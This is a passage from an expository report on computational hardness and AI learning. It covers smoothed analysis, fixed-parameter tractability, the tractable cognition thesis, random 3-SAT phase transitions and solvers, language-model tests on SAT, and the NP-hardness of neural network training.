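Smoothed analysis weakens a hardness proof when the hard inputs depend on a precise coincidence, such as points almost exactly on a boundary. It has little effect on hardness that is already typical of random inputs. *From smoothed analysis to backward error* (2026) gives an example from linear algebra, where an algorithm may learn about an n-by-n matrix only by multiplying it by vectors. Solving a linear system this way takes a number of multiplications proportional to n, and no noise chosen independently of the matrix helps. A random Gaussian matrix is already hard, and adding Gaussian noise to it gives another random Gaussian matrix. The same reasoning applies to predicting AES outputs without the key, since uniformly random inputs stay uniformly random when some of their bits are flipped at random.

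A relaxed standard like that of Chandrasekaran and colleagues can remove even this kind of hardness, but only by requiring less of the learner. If each bit flips with probability 5%, the parity of 50 bits stays the same only 50.3% of the time, so a learner that has to match this score needs to do barely better than guessing.

Nobody appears to have published a smoothed analysis of AI-by-Learning, but noise alone is unlikely to overturn the Ingenia Theorem. Random bit flips might disrupt Hirahara's hard instances, because the perfect programs there compute parity functions, whose output can change when one bit flips. But the theorem covers every samplable distribution, so an adversary could write each input bit 101 times and have the target program take a majority vote. With 5% of bits flipped, a vote would go wrong less than once in 10³⁰ times, so the hardness would probably survive.

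Human behaviour is only partly robust to noise. Most typing errors don't change how a reader responds, but a one-letter error can turn "the patient is now breathing" into "the patient is not breathing". The positive results about learning apply best to behaviour that doesn't depend on such details, and nobody has measured how much of human behaviour is like that.

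## Fixed-parameter tractability, when the cost depends on one small quantity

Some NP-hard problems are hard only when one particular quantity in the input is large. If that quantity stays small in practice, an algorithm can be fast even on very large inputs. Rod Downey and Michael Fellows founded the theory of such cases, called parameterized complexity, in the 1990s. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in at most f(k) × nᶜ steps. Here n is the input size, c is a constant that doesn't depend on k, and f can be any computable function, however fast it grows.

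### A search tree for vertex cover

Suppose a database holds 10,000 measurements, and some pairs of them contradict each other. An analyst wants to remove every contradiction by deleting at most 20 measurements. If we draw each measurement as a node and each contradiction as a link, the analyst is looking for a vertex cover, a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every link. Finding a small vertex cover is NP-hard, and there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ sets of 20 nodes to check.

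A search tree is far quicker, as van Rooij (2003), in *Tractable Cognition*, explains in a dissertation on complexity theory and psychology. A slightly simplified version works like this:

1. Pick any link that the chosen nodes don't cover yet. At least one of its two ends must be in the cover.
2. Choose one end. This covers all of that node's links and uses up one of the 20 choices.
3. Continue until no uncovered links remain. If the choices run out first, go back and try the other end of an earlier link.

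To look for a cover of at most two nodes in the row A–B–C–D–E, we start with the link A–B. If we choose A, three links remain and no single node covers them all. If we choose B, only C–D and D–E remain, and D covers both, so B and D form a cover.

Each step has two options and there are at most 20 steps, so the tree has at most 2²⁰ branches, or about a million. With roughly n steps of work on each, the total is about 10 billion. The table compares this with checking every set, for n = 10,000 and a billion steps a second, counting one step per set:

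| k | Search tree (2ᵏ × n steps) | Every set of k nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 milliseconds | 26 years |
| 10 | 10 milliseconds | 9 × 10¹⁶ years |
| 20 | 10 seconds | 10⁴⁵ years |
| 40 | 127 days | 4 × 10⁹⁵ years |

The analyst can also shrink the problem before searching. The analyst must delete any measurement that contradicts more than 20 others, because keeping it would mean deleting all of them. Each remaining measurement then contradicts at most 20 others, so deleting 20 measurements can resolve contradictions among at most 20 + 20 × 20 = 420 measurements. If more than 420 still have contradictions, there is no solution. Van Rooij also cites an algorithm that takes about 1.28ᵏ + kn steps. At k = 100, 1.28ᵏ is about 50 billion, while 2ᵏ is about 10³⁰.

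### Parameters that don't help

A small parameter does not guarantee a fast algorithm. Suppose the analyst instead wants to keep 20 measurements, no two of which contradict each other. The parameter is just as small, but the search tree no longer works because thousands of measurements could be the next one to keep. The known algorithms have running times with k in the exponent of n, which makes them impractical for k = 20 and n = 10,000.

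Nobody can yet prove that such a problem has no fixed-parameter algorithm, so theorists rely on W[1]-hardness, which resembles NP-hardness. W[1] is a class of parameterized problems that contains all the fixed-parameter tractable ones and, most theorists believe, others too. A problem is W[1]-hard if every problem in W[1] reduces to it with a new parameter that may depend on the old one but not on n, so small parameters stay small. If anyone found a fixed-parameter algorithm for one W[1]-hard problem, every problem in W[1] would have one. The standard example of a W[1]-hard problem is finding k Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Keeping 20 compatible measurements is W[1]-hard because it is the same problem with compatibility in place of friendship.

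Some parameters are even less useful. Deciding whether three colours are enough for a network is NP-hard, so fixing the number of colours at three doesn't give a polynomial-time algorithm.

### Type inference in ML

The compiler for the programming language ML works out the type of every expression, such as "number" or "function from numbers to text", without the programmer having to state it. In 1990 Harry Mairson, and independently Assaf Kfoury, Jerzy Tiuryn and Paweł Urzyczyn, proved that this requires exponential time in the worst case, without relying on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. Many programmers had believed it took polynomial time, until researchers found short programs with enormous types. One such program defines a simple function, then a pair containing two copies of it, then a pair containing two copies of that pair, and so on. Each copy can have its own type, so after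 30 doublings the compiler has to describe a type with about a billion parts.

ML programmers carried on as before, and Downey and Fellows explain why. Type inference takes about 2ᵏ × n steps, where n is the length of the program and k is how deeply it nests its definitions. Normally k is at most 5, and at k = 5 a program of a million symbols needs about 32 million steps. The programmers had kept k small without knowing that it mattered, because people find deeply nested definitions hard to read.

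### The tractable cognition thesis

Psychologists meet the same problem when they describe what the mind computes. Many of their theories propose functions that are NP-hard to compute, yet people perform the tasks in seconds. The tractable cognition thesis holds that the mind can compute only tractable functions, so a theory that requires more must be wrong as it stands. *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (van Rooij, 2008) argues that if "tractable" means polynomial time, the thesis may exclude true theories. It proposes instead that cognitive functions are fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in ordinary life.

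Several kinds of model fit this pattern:

- **Planning.** If only 15 yes-or-no facts matter to a plan, there are at most 32,768 possible situations, and a computer can search through them directly.
- **Bayesian inference.** Updating beliefs about many connected variables is NP-hard in general. If the variables form a network close to a tree, the cost is exponential only in a number called the treewidth, which measures how far the network is from being a tree. With 1,000 yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 10, the work is roughly 2¹¹ × 1,000, or 2 million steps.
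- **Coherence.** In one theory of reasoning, people accept some beliefs and reject others so as to satisfy as many constraints as possible. Constraints that two beliefs should stand or fall together are easy to handle by themselves. Van Rooij proved that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of constraints of the opposite kind, where accepting one belief counts against accepting another.

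The most detailed case is analogy. In Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, people understand an atom as a small solar system by matching the relations in one description to those in the other. Two descriptions with 6 elements each allow 13,327 mappings, and with 18 elements each the number exceeds the age of the universe in seconds. An early implementation ran quickly on the atom comparison but slowly on one between a composer and a general. Its programmers suspected that the second pair was harder because its descriptions were flat, with few relations between relations.

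*Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models* (van Rooij, Evans and colleagues, 2008) proved this guess wrong. Neither flatness nor the number of things that each relation connects accounts for the hardness, although psychologists had evidence that human memory keeps the latter small. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of objects, which is 2 in each description of the atom example and 6 in the other example. There are 7 ways to match two objects with two others, if some or all may stay unmatched, and 13,327 ways to match six with six. Once the objects are matched, little is left to decide, because a relation can only correspond to one that connects the matching objects.

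A student thesis at Radboud University, *Why is a raven like a writing desk?* (2015), tested this prediction by asking people to match squares on the two sides of a screen. People took longer and found worse matches when there were more squares. That agrees with the theory, but most rival theories would also predict that more objects make the task harder. *Tractability and the computational mind*, a review chapter, describes several cases in which fixed-parameter tractability fits human performance better than polynomial time does, but also one in social reasoning in which the difficulty people experience doesn't match the computational complexity.

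### Looking for a parameter in AI-by-Learning

Van Rooij, the Ingenia Theorem's lead author, therefore has long experience of finding tractable cases of NP-hard problems. Van Rooij's 2003 dissertation criticised psychologists who abandoned a whole framework because one theory in it was intractable. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, for example, had rejected logic as a model of everyday reasoning because checking beliefs for consistency is NP-hard, but the Bayesian framework they preferred has the same problem. Van Rooij advised revising the theory to cover a more realistic set of inputs.

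The later paper *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing* (van Rooij, 2015) gives this advice a formal basis. Van Rooij writes that a theory may be an overgeneralisation, meaning that it describes a capacity correctly on every input people can handle and is intractable only because it also covers inputs they can't. In these terms, Guerzhoy's objection to the 2024 proof is that AI-by-Learning may be an overgeneralisation of the task engineers face, because it includes every samplable distribution.

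The formal problem has few candidate parameters because its input consists only of the length limit K and a way of drawing samples from D.

Bounding K makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable. A learner can try every program of up to K bits on enough examples, which takes about 2ᴷ trials. This is feasible for K = 30 but not for K = 1,000, and nobody expects 30 bits to describe human behaviour. Bounding n, the length of a situation, helps only trivially, because a learner could then memorise all 2ⁿ situations. Bounding the number of behaviours doesn't help, since the proof uses only two.

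A useful parameter would have to describe the structure of D, such as how many features of a situation affect the response. The proof lets D be any samplable distribution, so it doesn't bound such a quantity or show that the problem stays hard when the quantity is small.

A parameter can be small even if capacities such as language apply to an unlimited range of situations, as van Rooij and colleagues stress, just as infinitely many networks have a vertex cover of 20 nodes. Their better defence is that the theorem holds even if all of human cognition is tractable, because a program that runs quickly can still be hard to find. So even if a small parameter explains how people make analogies quickly, it doesn't necessarily help a machine learn to make them.

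However, learning is a human capacity, so the tractable cognition thesis applies to it too. If the thesis is true, whatever people learn from one another must have some property that makes it tractable for a brain to learn, though the thesis doesn't identify that property.

*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) shows what a stronger hardness result would look like. It proves that finding the smallest part of a trained network that reproduces the network's output is NP-hard. The problem remains W[1]-hard even when twelve parameters, including the size of the part and the largest weight in the network, are all small together. A critic therefore can't answer the result by pointing out that one of those quantities is small in practice. No comparable analysis of AI-by-Learning seems to exist.

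### Parameters in learning and network training

The number of terms is an obvious parameter for formulas like Servedio's, but keeping it small doesn't help a proper learner, whose task is already NP-hard with three terms. The improper learner considers (2n)ᵏ conditions for k terms. This is polynomial for every fixed k, but the exponent grows with k, so this method doesn't make the task fixed-parameter tractable. With n = 100, ten terms give 10²³ conditions. The exponent also grows with k in known algorithms for noisy parity with k relevant bits. In 2023 Cornelius Brand, Robert Ganian and Kirill Simonov extended PAC learning to handle such distinctions by formally defining fixed-parameter learnability and developing methods for ruling it out.

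For neural networks, theorists have mostly studied training, the search for weights that fit given data. In *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, Froese and Hertrich (2023) consider networks with one layer of k hidden neurons, each of which outputs 0 for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on. The data are n points, each described by d numbers and labeled with another number. The best known general algorithm for finding optimal weights takes about 2ᵏ × n^(dk) steps, ignoring smaller factors. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, that is about 2 million steps for one neuron and 10²⁵ for four.

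Froese and Hertrich prove that training a neural network is NP-hard even when the data have only two dimensions. In their proof, the network's output is 0 over most of the plane, except in a set of strips. Across each strip, the output rises to 1, stays there and falls back to 0, which takes four neurons. The data points are placed so that each strip must take one of a fixed set of angles, and each angle represents a choice. The network can fit all the points exactly only if these choices solve a version of SAT in which each clause must contain exactly one true variable.

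That proof needs many neurons, but training can be hard even with few. With four neurons and exact fitting, the problem is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the dimension d. Froese, Hertrich and Rolf Niedermeier had shown in *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021) that it is W[1]-hard with a single neuron if some error is allowed. They left finding parameters that do make training tractable as a challenge for future work.

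Froese and Hertrich found one tractable case. Training is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of neurons and the dimension together if the data can be fitted exactly and the network computes a convex (bowl-shaped) function. Few practical tasks are likely to involve only convex functions. In 2023, Brand, Ganian and Mathis Rocton found further tractable cases for networks with restricted architectures.

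These results concern perfect training of small networks. Because the hardness holds when the minimum error is zero, it also rules out fast algorithms that guarantee an error within ten times the minimum, since ten times zero is zero. It doesn't rule out fast algorithms that allow a small fixed amount of extra error, which is usually all a developer needs. It also doesn't apply to large networks. A network with at least as many neurons as data points can fit any consistent labels exactly, and *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the weights in a network with two hidden layers when the first is large enough. But fitting the training data doesn't guarantee good predictions on new data, so this doesn't settle whether large networks learn anything useful.

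### What one would have to measure

Someone who claims that human behaviour is learnable because it has a small parameter has to name the parameter and find a learner whose running time depends on it in a known way. Van Rooij notes that any problem in NP is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is the size of the whole input, so the label alone means little. How fast the function f grows also matters. If f(k) is 2ᵏ, then k = 20 gives a factor of about a million. If f(k) is 2^(k²), the factor is already 33 million at k = 5, and at k = 20 it has 121 digits.

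The other half of the claim is empirical. To test it, researchers would need a representative sample of situations and a way to determine k in each, so that they could measure the share in which k is small enough. An average would be misleading, because a few situations with a large k can account for most of the total computation, and an AI that is allowed to fail occasionally can skip those. If k is at most 20 in 95% of the situations that arise in a job, a learner that handles only those might be good enough for many purposes.

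They would also have to check how k changes as tasks get longer. If a novel requires a writer to keep track of ten times as many interacting facts as a short story, a parameter that is small for stories may be too large to help with novels. Slow growth would be harmless, because 2ᵏ is no larger than n as long as k is no larger than the base-2 logarithm of n. Pantsar, a philosopher of mathematics, makes the related proposal of assessing complexity for the algorithms and input sizes relevant to humans.

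People can keep only a few items in mind at once, so it is plausible that some such quantity is small. But a small quantity may not make the task tractable. Memory does seem to limit how many things a relation connects, for example, but the study of analogy found that this limit does not make analogy tractable. People can also write things down, so a quantity that is small in conversation may be large in a legal contract or a computer program. Experiments like the one with squares vary a parameter in a single laboratory task, and nobody appears to have measured one across a broad sample of the tasks people do.

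## Phase transitions in satisfiability, and where the hard instances are

In the vertex cover example, one number separated the easy inputs from the hard ones. In the early 1990s, researchers found a similar number for randomly generated logical formulas, and for a while it looked like a general guide to which inputs of an NP-hard problem are hard.

The formulas belong to 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which a formula is a list of clauses, each with three variables or their negations joined by "or". An assignment of true and false values has to satisfy every clause. This formula has four clauses:

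- not a, or b, or c
- not a, or b, or not c
- not a, or not b, or c
- not a, or not b, or not c

Each clause rules out one of the eight ways to set its three variables. The first fails only if a is true and both b and c are false. Together the four clauses rule out every assignment in which a is true, so a has to be false, while b and c can take any value. If we add four more clauses with "a" in place of "not a", no assignment is left and the formula is unsatisfiable. Deciding whether a formula of this kind is satisfiable is called 3-SAT, and it is NP-complete.

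### The peak in solving cost

*Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, 1991) reported experiments on four NP-hard problems, including satisfiability and network colouring. Other researchers had found colouring "almost always easy" on random networks. Cheeseman and colleagues suspected that trivial cases were masking the hard ones, so they simplified each network before searching. With three colours, for example, a node with only two neighbours can always be coloured last, so they removed it. These steps solved all the "hard" networks they had built by hand. For the random networks that these steps did not solve, the search took far more computation near one average number of links per node. At the same point, the probability that a colouring existed fell from almost 1 to almost 0. They called this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing at a particular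 temperature.

Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, found a simple way to generate hard random formulas. For each formula, they fixed the number of variables and clauses, then built each clause by picking three different variables at random and negating each with probability one half. They varied the ratio of clauses to variables and counted the steps of a backtracking search. With 50 variables, the median count was low at small ratios, peaked at a ratio of about 4.3 and fell again at higher ratios. About half of the formulas at the peak were satisfiable.

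Crawford and Auton (1996), in *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT*, repeated this on several million formulas with up to 300 variables. The ratio at which half the formulas are satisfiable fell from about 4.55 for 20 variables (91 clauses) to 4.27 for 200 variables (854 clauses), and the drop from satisfiable to unsatisfiable became steeper as the formulas grew. The usual figure for very large formulas is 4.267, which physicists calculated later.

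### Why the middle is hard

A random clause rules out one eighth of all assignments, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has on average 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions. The last column of the table gives the average number of clauses that become shorter when a solver sets one variable. A clause becomes shorter when the setting makes one of its three literals false.

| Clauses, for 100 variables | Average number of solutions | Satisfiable formulas | Clauses shortened by one choice |
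|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 × 10¹² | almost all | 4.5 |
| 428 | 200,000 | about half | 6.4 |
| 600 | 0.00002 | fewer than 1 in 50,000 | 9 |

With 300 clauses there are so many solutions that a sensible search soon runs into one. With 600, each choice restricts the others so much that a contradiction appears after a few choices, and the solver can abandon that branch early. In between, a formula has few solutions or none but a great many assignments that satisfy nearly everything. A solver can set most of the variables before it discovers that an early choice was wrong. (The average of 200,000 solutions at 428 clauses is misleading, because a minority of formulas with enormous numbers of solutions accounts for most of it.)

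This explanation attributes hardness to the amount of searching, not to the threshold itself. 2-SAT formulas, in which every clause has two options, also change abruptly from satisfiable to unsatisfiable, at a ratio of 1, yet a fast algorithm solves all of them. Cheeseman and colleagues had expected tractable problems to have no such boundary, or to have one only at limited sizes.

The ratio at which running time starts to grow exponentially also depends on the solver. Demopoulos, San Miguel Aguirre and colleagues measured how running time grows with the number of variables at a fixed ratio. One solver's running time went from polynomial to exponential growth near a ratio of 3.8 and another's near 3, both well below the threshold. Survey propagation, a method that the physicists Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina announced in 2002, can find solutions to random formulas with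 a million variables at a ratio of 4.2, but it cannot prove that a formula has no solution.

Formulas on either side of the threshold are only relatively easy. Gent and Walsh (1994) found rare formulas that were extraordinarily hard in a region where most are easy. Crawford and Auton looked for such formulas below the threshold and found none, so they may be partly due to the particular solver or way of generating formulas. Above the threshold, running time at any fixed ratio still grows exponentially for the backtracking solvers used in these experiments. When such a solver reports that a formula has no solution, it has in effect written out a proof in a simple logical system called resolution. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* explains that the length of the shortest such proof is therefore a lower bound on the running time. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi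 proved in 1988 that these proofs are exponentially long for almost all random formulas at a fixed ratio above the threshold. A higher ratio makes the proofs shorter, but their length still grows exponentially. Daniely and colleagues used a conjecture about refuting random formulas in this region to show that learning is hard.

### The threshold as a theorem

For decades the existence of the threshold was a conjecture. Ehud Friedgut proved in the 1990s that the drop from satisfiable to unsatisfiable becomes sharp as formulas grow, but his result didn't rule out that the location of the drop keeps shifting as n increases. In *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (2014), Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun proved that the drop approaches a fixed location when k, the number of options per clause, is large enough. Their proof confirmed the values that physicists had predicted, but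 it doesn't cover 3-SAT.

Carenini proved the remaining cases this year, and an internal OpenAI model produced another proof shortly afterwards (Gamarnik, 2026, *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*). A fixed threshold has now been proved to exist for every k of at least 3.

The OpenAI proof turns on frozen variables, which take the same value in every solution. In the four-clause formula above, a is frozen and b and c are not. Adding a random clause to a satisfiable formula makes it unsatisfiable only if all three of its variables are frozen, each to the value that the clause doesn't want. If f of the n variables are frozen, this has probability (f/2n)³. With n = 1,000 that is 1 in 64 when 500 variables are frozen and 1 in 8,000 when 100 are. The proof then goes roughly as follows:

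1. Add random clauses one at a time until the formula becomes unsatisfiable. Averaged over this process, few variables are frozen.
2. A single clause therefore has little influence on when the formula breaks, so the breaking point varies by much less than n from one random formula to another.
3. Compare one large formula with two separate smaller ones that have the same total number of variables and, on average, of clauses. The large one is at least as likely to be satisfiable as both of the smaller ones together.
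4. So the typical breaking ratio for large formulas cannot fall much below the ratio for smaller ones, and it has to settle at a limit.

The theorem does not give the limit for 3-SAT. The value 4.267 comes from a method from physics that has given correct answers wherever mathematicians have checked it but has no general proof, and older proofs place the threshold only between about 3.52 and 4.49. The theorem also does not cover running time, whose peak near the threshold remains an experimental finding about particular solvers.

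### How modern solvers search

Modern SAT solvers combine guessing with a way of learning from mistakes, called conflict-driven clause learning. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, summarise the steps:

1. Guess a value for some variable.
2. Propagate. If all but one of a clause's options have failed, the last one must hold, and this may force further values.
3. When two clauses force opposite values, work out which earlier choices caused the conflict and add a new clause that forbids this combination.
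4. Jump back to the latest choice that still matters, and continue.

Suppose the four clauses above are part of a larger formula. The solver guesses that a is true, then sets 20 variables that have nothing to do with b or c, and then guesses that b is true. The third clause forces c to be true and the fourth forces it to be false. The solver learns the clause "not a, or not b" and jumps back over the 20 unrelated guesses. With a true, the new clause makes b false. The first two clauses then conflict in the same way, so after two conflicts the solver has learned that a is false. A plain backtracking search would change the last of the 20 guesses and meet the same contradictions again. It could go through all 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, before it changed a.

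Solvers also restart often, keeping the clauses they have learned, and prefer to guess variables that were involved in recent conflicts.

SAT solvers do much better on industrial formulas than worst-case results alone would suggest. Kautz and Selman reported that by 2003 engineers routinely used them to check hardware designs, with formulas of up to a million variables. By contrast, a single random formula with 700 variables had taken about 25 days of computing. The blog post *SAT Solvers* (2009) describes a workshop where the verification researcher Ed Clarke and others said that their solvers easily handled all the instances that arise naturally.

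SAT solvers can't handle every formula that arises in practice. They fail, for example, on formulas that encode breaking a full-strength cipher. Engineers also choose which problems to give a solver and rewrite those it can't handle, so the formulas they see are not a fair sample. But the gap between 700 variables and a million is so large that it needs an explanation.

### What makes industrial formulas easier

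One candidate is the backdoor, which Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman introduced in 2003. A backdoor is a set of variables that, once set correctly, lets simple propagation solve the rest. In a logistics problem with nearly 7,000 variables, they found a backdoor of only 12. A solver given those 12 would have at most 4,096 combinations to try and could finish almost at once. This is the small-parameter idea again, with the size of the backdoor as k.

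The mathematics of backdoors is sound but covers only some cases. Many industrial formulas have no known backdoor small enough to make trying every setting of its variables feasible. A solver also isn't given the backdoor in advance, and finding a smallest one is itself hard. For an unsatisfiable formula, the backdoor has to work for every setting of its variables, not just one, which usually makes it larger.

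Community structure is a looser idea. In many industrial formulas, the variables fall into groups that mostly share clauses with one another, as the parts of a chip mostly interact with nearby parts. Carlos Ansótegui, Jesús Giráldez-Cru and Jordi Levy found in 2012 that this structure is strong in industrial formulas and weak in random ones. Later work linked it to solver running times. But it has a serious flaw as an explanation of solver speed, because Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia proved in 2016 that random formulas with pronounced communities can still take clause-learning solvers exponential time.

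A 2021 study looked instead at communities nested inside communities. Antonina Kolokolova, who later helped to prove the Ingenia Theorem, was a co-author. Measurements of the nesting predicted running times well and separated easy industrial formulas from hard random ones, and the earlier counterexamples did not apply. But the team did not prove that such formulas are easy. They wrote that no known property of formulas both guaranteed a fast solution and tracked actual running times across a large share of industrial cases. Community structure covers more industrial formulas than backdoors do but lacks their guarantee of a fast solution, and nobody has a full account of why the solvers work.

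Structure alone doesn't make a formula easy either. The statement that 20 pigeons fit into 19 holes, one to a hole, can be written as a very regular formula with 380 variables. It is obviously false, but every resolution proof that such a statement is false is exponentially long, so an ordinary clause-learning solver can't refute it in a reasonable time.

The ratio of clauses to variables doesn't help to sort such cases. Crawford and Auton warned against comparing the ratio of, say, a scheduling formula with their results, because the threshold depends heavily on how the formulas were generated. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) found a similar region where sets of English sentences switched from mostly consistent to mostly inconsistent, and its position likewise depended on which kinds of sentence were allowed.

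Crawford and Auton gave a reason to take random formulas seriously. Real problems have regularities, and a good algorithm uses them to simplify the problem. Once it has used them all, they suggested, what remains will presumably look random and require search. If that remainder were large, the hardness of random formulas would carry over to natural problems. Ciphers are designed to make it large. In the million-variable hardware formulas it must usually be small, or the solvers would not finish. It is an open question how large it would be in the search for a program that imitates people, and the threshold for random 3-SAT does not help answer it.

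People also move problems away from the hard region on purpose. Crawford and Auton point out that most commercial problems involve finding the cheapest solution that meets some requirements. When the cost limit is set at the lowest achievable cost, the problem has few solutions and many near misses. If the search then takes too long, the company raises the limit and accepts a slightly more expensive plan. An AI doing a job could do the same wherever its employer does not insist on the optimum.

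### Language models on random 3-SAT

Since 2025 several groups have given random 3-SAT formulas to language models to see whether the models reason or rely on surface patterns. In nearly all of these tests the model answers by writing text alone and cannot run a solver.

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 on about 5,000 formulas with at most 10 variables. Some formulas were written as lists of numbers and others as puzzles about which dishes to order for a group with different tastes. When the models had to find a solution, accuracy was high at small and large ratios of clauses to variables, but for most models it dropped to about 10% in the hard region. R1 did better in the hard region than the others did in the easy ones. It wrote more for longer formulas,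 while the other models' answers stayed about the same length. Its written reasoning resembled a real search, with guesses, propagation and backtracking. Most of its failures were careless mistakes, such as stopping before it had tried every branch or checking only 47 of 48 clauses.

These failures have little to do with NP-hardness. Ten variables have only 1,024 possible assignments, and a computer can check all of them against 43 clauses in far less than a second. The models, which are now old, failed because they could not carry out a long procedure without mistakes.

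Small random 3-SAT formulas reach the midpoint, where half are satisfiable, at a ratio of clauses to variables above 4.267. By Crawford and Auton's figures, the midpoint for formulas with three variables is about 19 clauses, a ratio of more than 6. *BeyondBench* (2025) sets its difficulty by the usual threshold, but its formulas have only 4 to 12 variables and ratios up to 4.5, so most of its random formulas should be satisfiable even at the top setting.

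In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on larger formulas. Their first experiment used 320 formulas with 75 variables at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models called nearly every formula satisfiable, so they were almost perfect at 3.5, where nearly all formulas are satisfiable, and almost always wrong from 5.0 upwards. Only GPT-5's share of "satisfiable" answers roughly followed the true share, though it fell much more gradually as the ratio rose.

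To remove the benefit of guessing, they then paired each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one made by a tiny edit, such as negating one variable in one clause. A model scored only if it judged both formulas correctly, so always answering "satisfiable" scores 0 and flipping a coin scores 25%. GPT-5 scored 79% with 25 variables. With 50 variables it scored 35%, but only about a fifth of its runs finished before the time limit. Models without long reasoning usually scored below 20% with 25 or more variables, worse than a coin flip, because they favored one answer.

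GPT-5 still performed well on 2-SAT pairs with up to 50 variables. This is consistent with search being the main obstacle, but 2-SAT formulas need fewer clauses to become unsatisfiable, so the inputs were also shorter.

Two other studies support this. *SATQuest* (2025) found that as problems grew, performance declined gradually for o3-mini and R1 but collapsed for weaker models. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested seven open reasoning models with 14 to 120 billion parameters on formulas with a planned structure. It required a valid assignment whenever a model answered "satisfiable", since a model can look accurate just by giving that answer often. Among formulas with 50 clauses, some structures were clearly harder than others, so here too the number of clauses alone did not determine the difficulty.

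The newest commercial model named in these studies, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do at the end of 2026. They do show how quickly the limit on problem size can rise. In the spring of 2025 most leading models failed on problems with 10 variables, and a model released that summer was right on most pairs with 25.

A model that is allowed to run programs can leave the search to a solver. Zhang and colleagues used MiniSat, a free solver from the early 2000s, to find the correct answer to every formula in their experiments, and a model could do the same. Hazra and colleagues recommend this division of labour, with the model proposing ideas and a solver guaranteeing that the search is complete. The model must then turn a problem stated in words into the right formula, which, as Zhang and colleagues note, takes expertise and careful checking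 even for people. R1's search was less orderly when the formula came as a menu puzzle than as a list of clauses, so translation is a likely source of errors for such a system.

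## Neural network training in theory and in practice

Neural network training, like SAT solving, works better in practice than theory would suggest, and nobody can fully explain why. Training matters more for forecasts than SAT solving does because developers use it to build the most capable AI systems. Theorists proved in the 1980s that finding weights that fit a set of examples is NP-hard even for tiny networks, but engineers now do it routinely for networks with billions of weights.

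### Three nodes

The best-known hardness theorem comes from Blum and Rivest's 1988 paper *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*. The network has n binary inputs, two hidden nodes that each receive all the inputs, and one output node that receives only the hidden nodes' results. Each node computes a weighted sum and outputs +1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. The problem is to decide whether some choice of weights and thresholds reproduces every label in a list of examples.

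Each hidden node acts as a plane that divides the inputs into two sides. If the output node computes "and", the network gives a positive answer only for points on the correct side of both planes. Blum and Rivest start from set splitting, an NP-complete problem in which one has to divide a set into two parts so that no subset on a given list falls entirely in one part. If the set is {1, 2, 3} and the listed subsets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, their method produces these examples:

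| Input | Label | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | + | always included |
| 100, 010, 001 | − | the elements 1, 2 and 3 |
| 110 | + | the subset {1, 2} |
| 011 | + | the subset {2, 3} |

To fit these labels, at least one of the two planes must cut off each negative point from 000, and neither plane may cut off a positive point. A plane that cut off both 100 and 010 would also cut off 110, because the effects of the two bits add up. Since 110 is positive, elements 1 and 2 need different planes. The same argument applies to elements 2 and 3. Two planes that fit the data therefore give a valid split, and vice versa. Here one plane cuts off the point for element 2, and the other cuts off the points for elements 1 and 3. Six more examples, which use three extra inputs, rule out output nodes that compute anything other than "and".

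The theorem is about fitting every example with a network that has exactly two hidden nodes. A year earlier, Stephen Judd had shown that fitting only two thirds of the examples can also be NP-hard, but his result was for irregular networks that grow with the number of inputs.

Blum and Rivest pointed out that a different network might make the same data easy. In their example, the output node computes whether the two hidden nodes have different outputs, and training is still NP-complete if inputs can take three values. The hidden nodes' outputs differ when their weighted sums, minus their thresholds, have opposite signs, which makes the product of the two differences negative. That product is a weighted sum of the inputs and their pairwise products. A single node that receives the pairwise products as extra inputs can therefore fit the same data, and linear programming finds its weights in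 polynomial time. With 100 inputs, this adds about 5,000 more. The improper learner for three-term formulas avoids NP-hardness in the same way, by multiplying out.

Adding hidden nodes doesn't always make training easier. Blum and Rivest proved that training a network with n inputs stays NP-complete with n² hidden nodes, or any other fixed power of n, if the output node must compute "and". But a plane can separate any one binary input from all the others, so a network with a hidden node for every negative example can always fit the data. The hard data sets must therefore have more negative examples than the network has hidden nodes, which means the difficulty depends on the network's size relative to its data.

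Back-propagation, the usual training method, was very slow in 1988, and Blum and Rivest took their theorem as further support for the view that training is intrinsically difficult. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) counts the theorem among the formal barriers that neural networks faced around the "AI winter" of the late 1980s and early 1990s, when funding and confidence fell, but doesn't claim that the theorem caused the winter.

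### Networks larger than necessary

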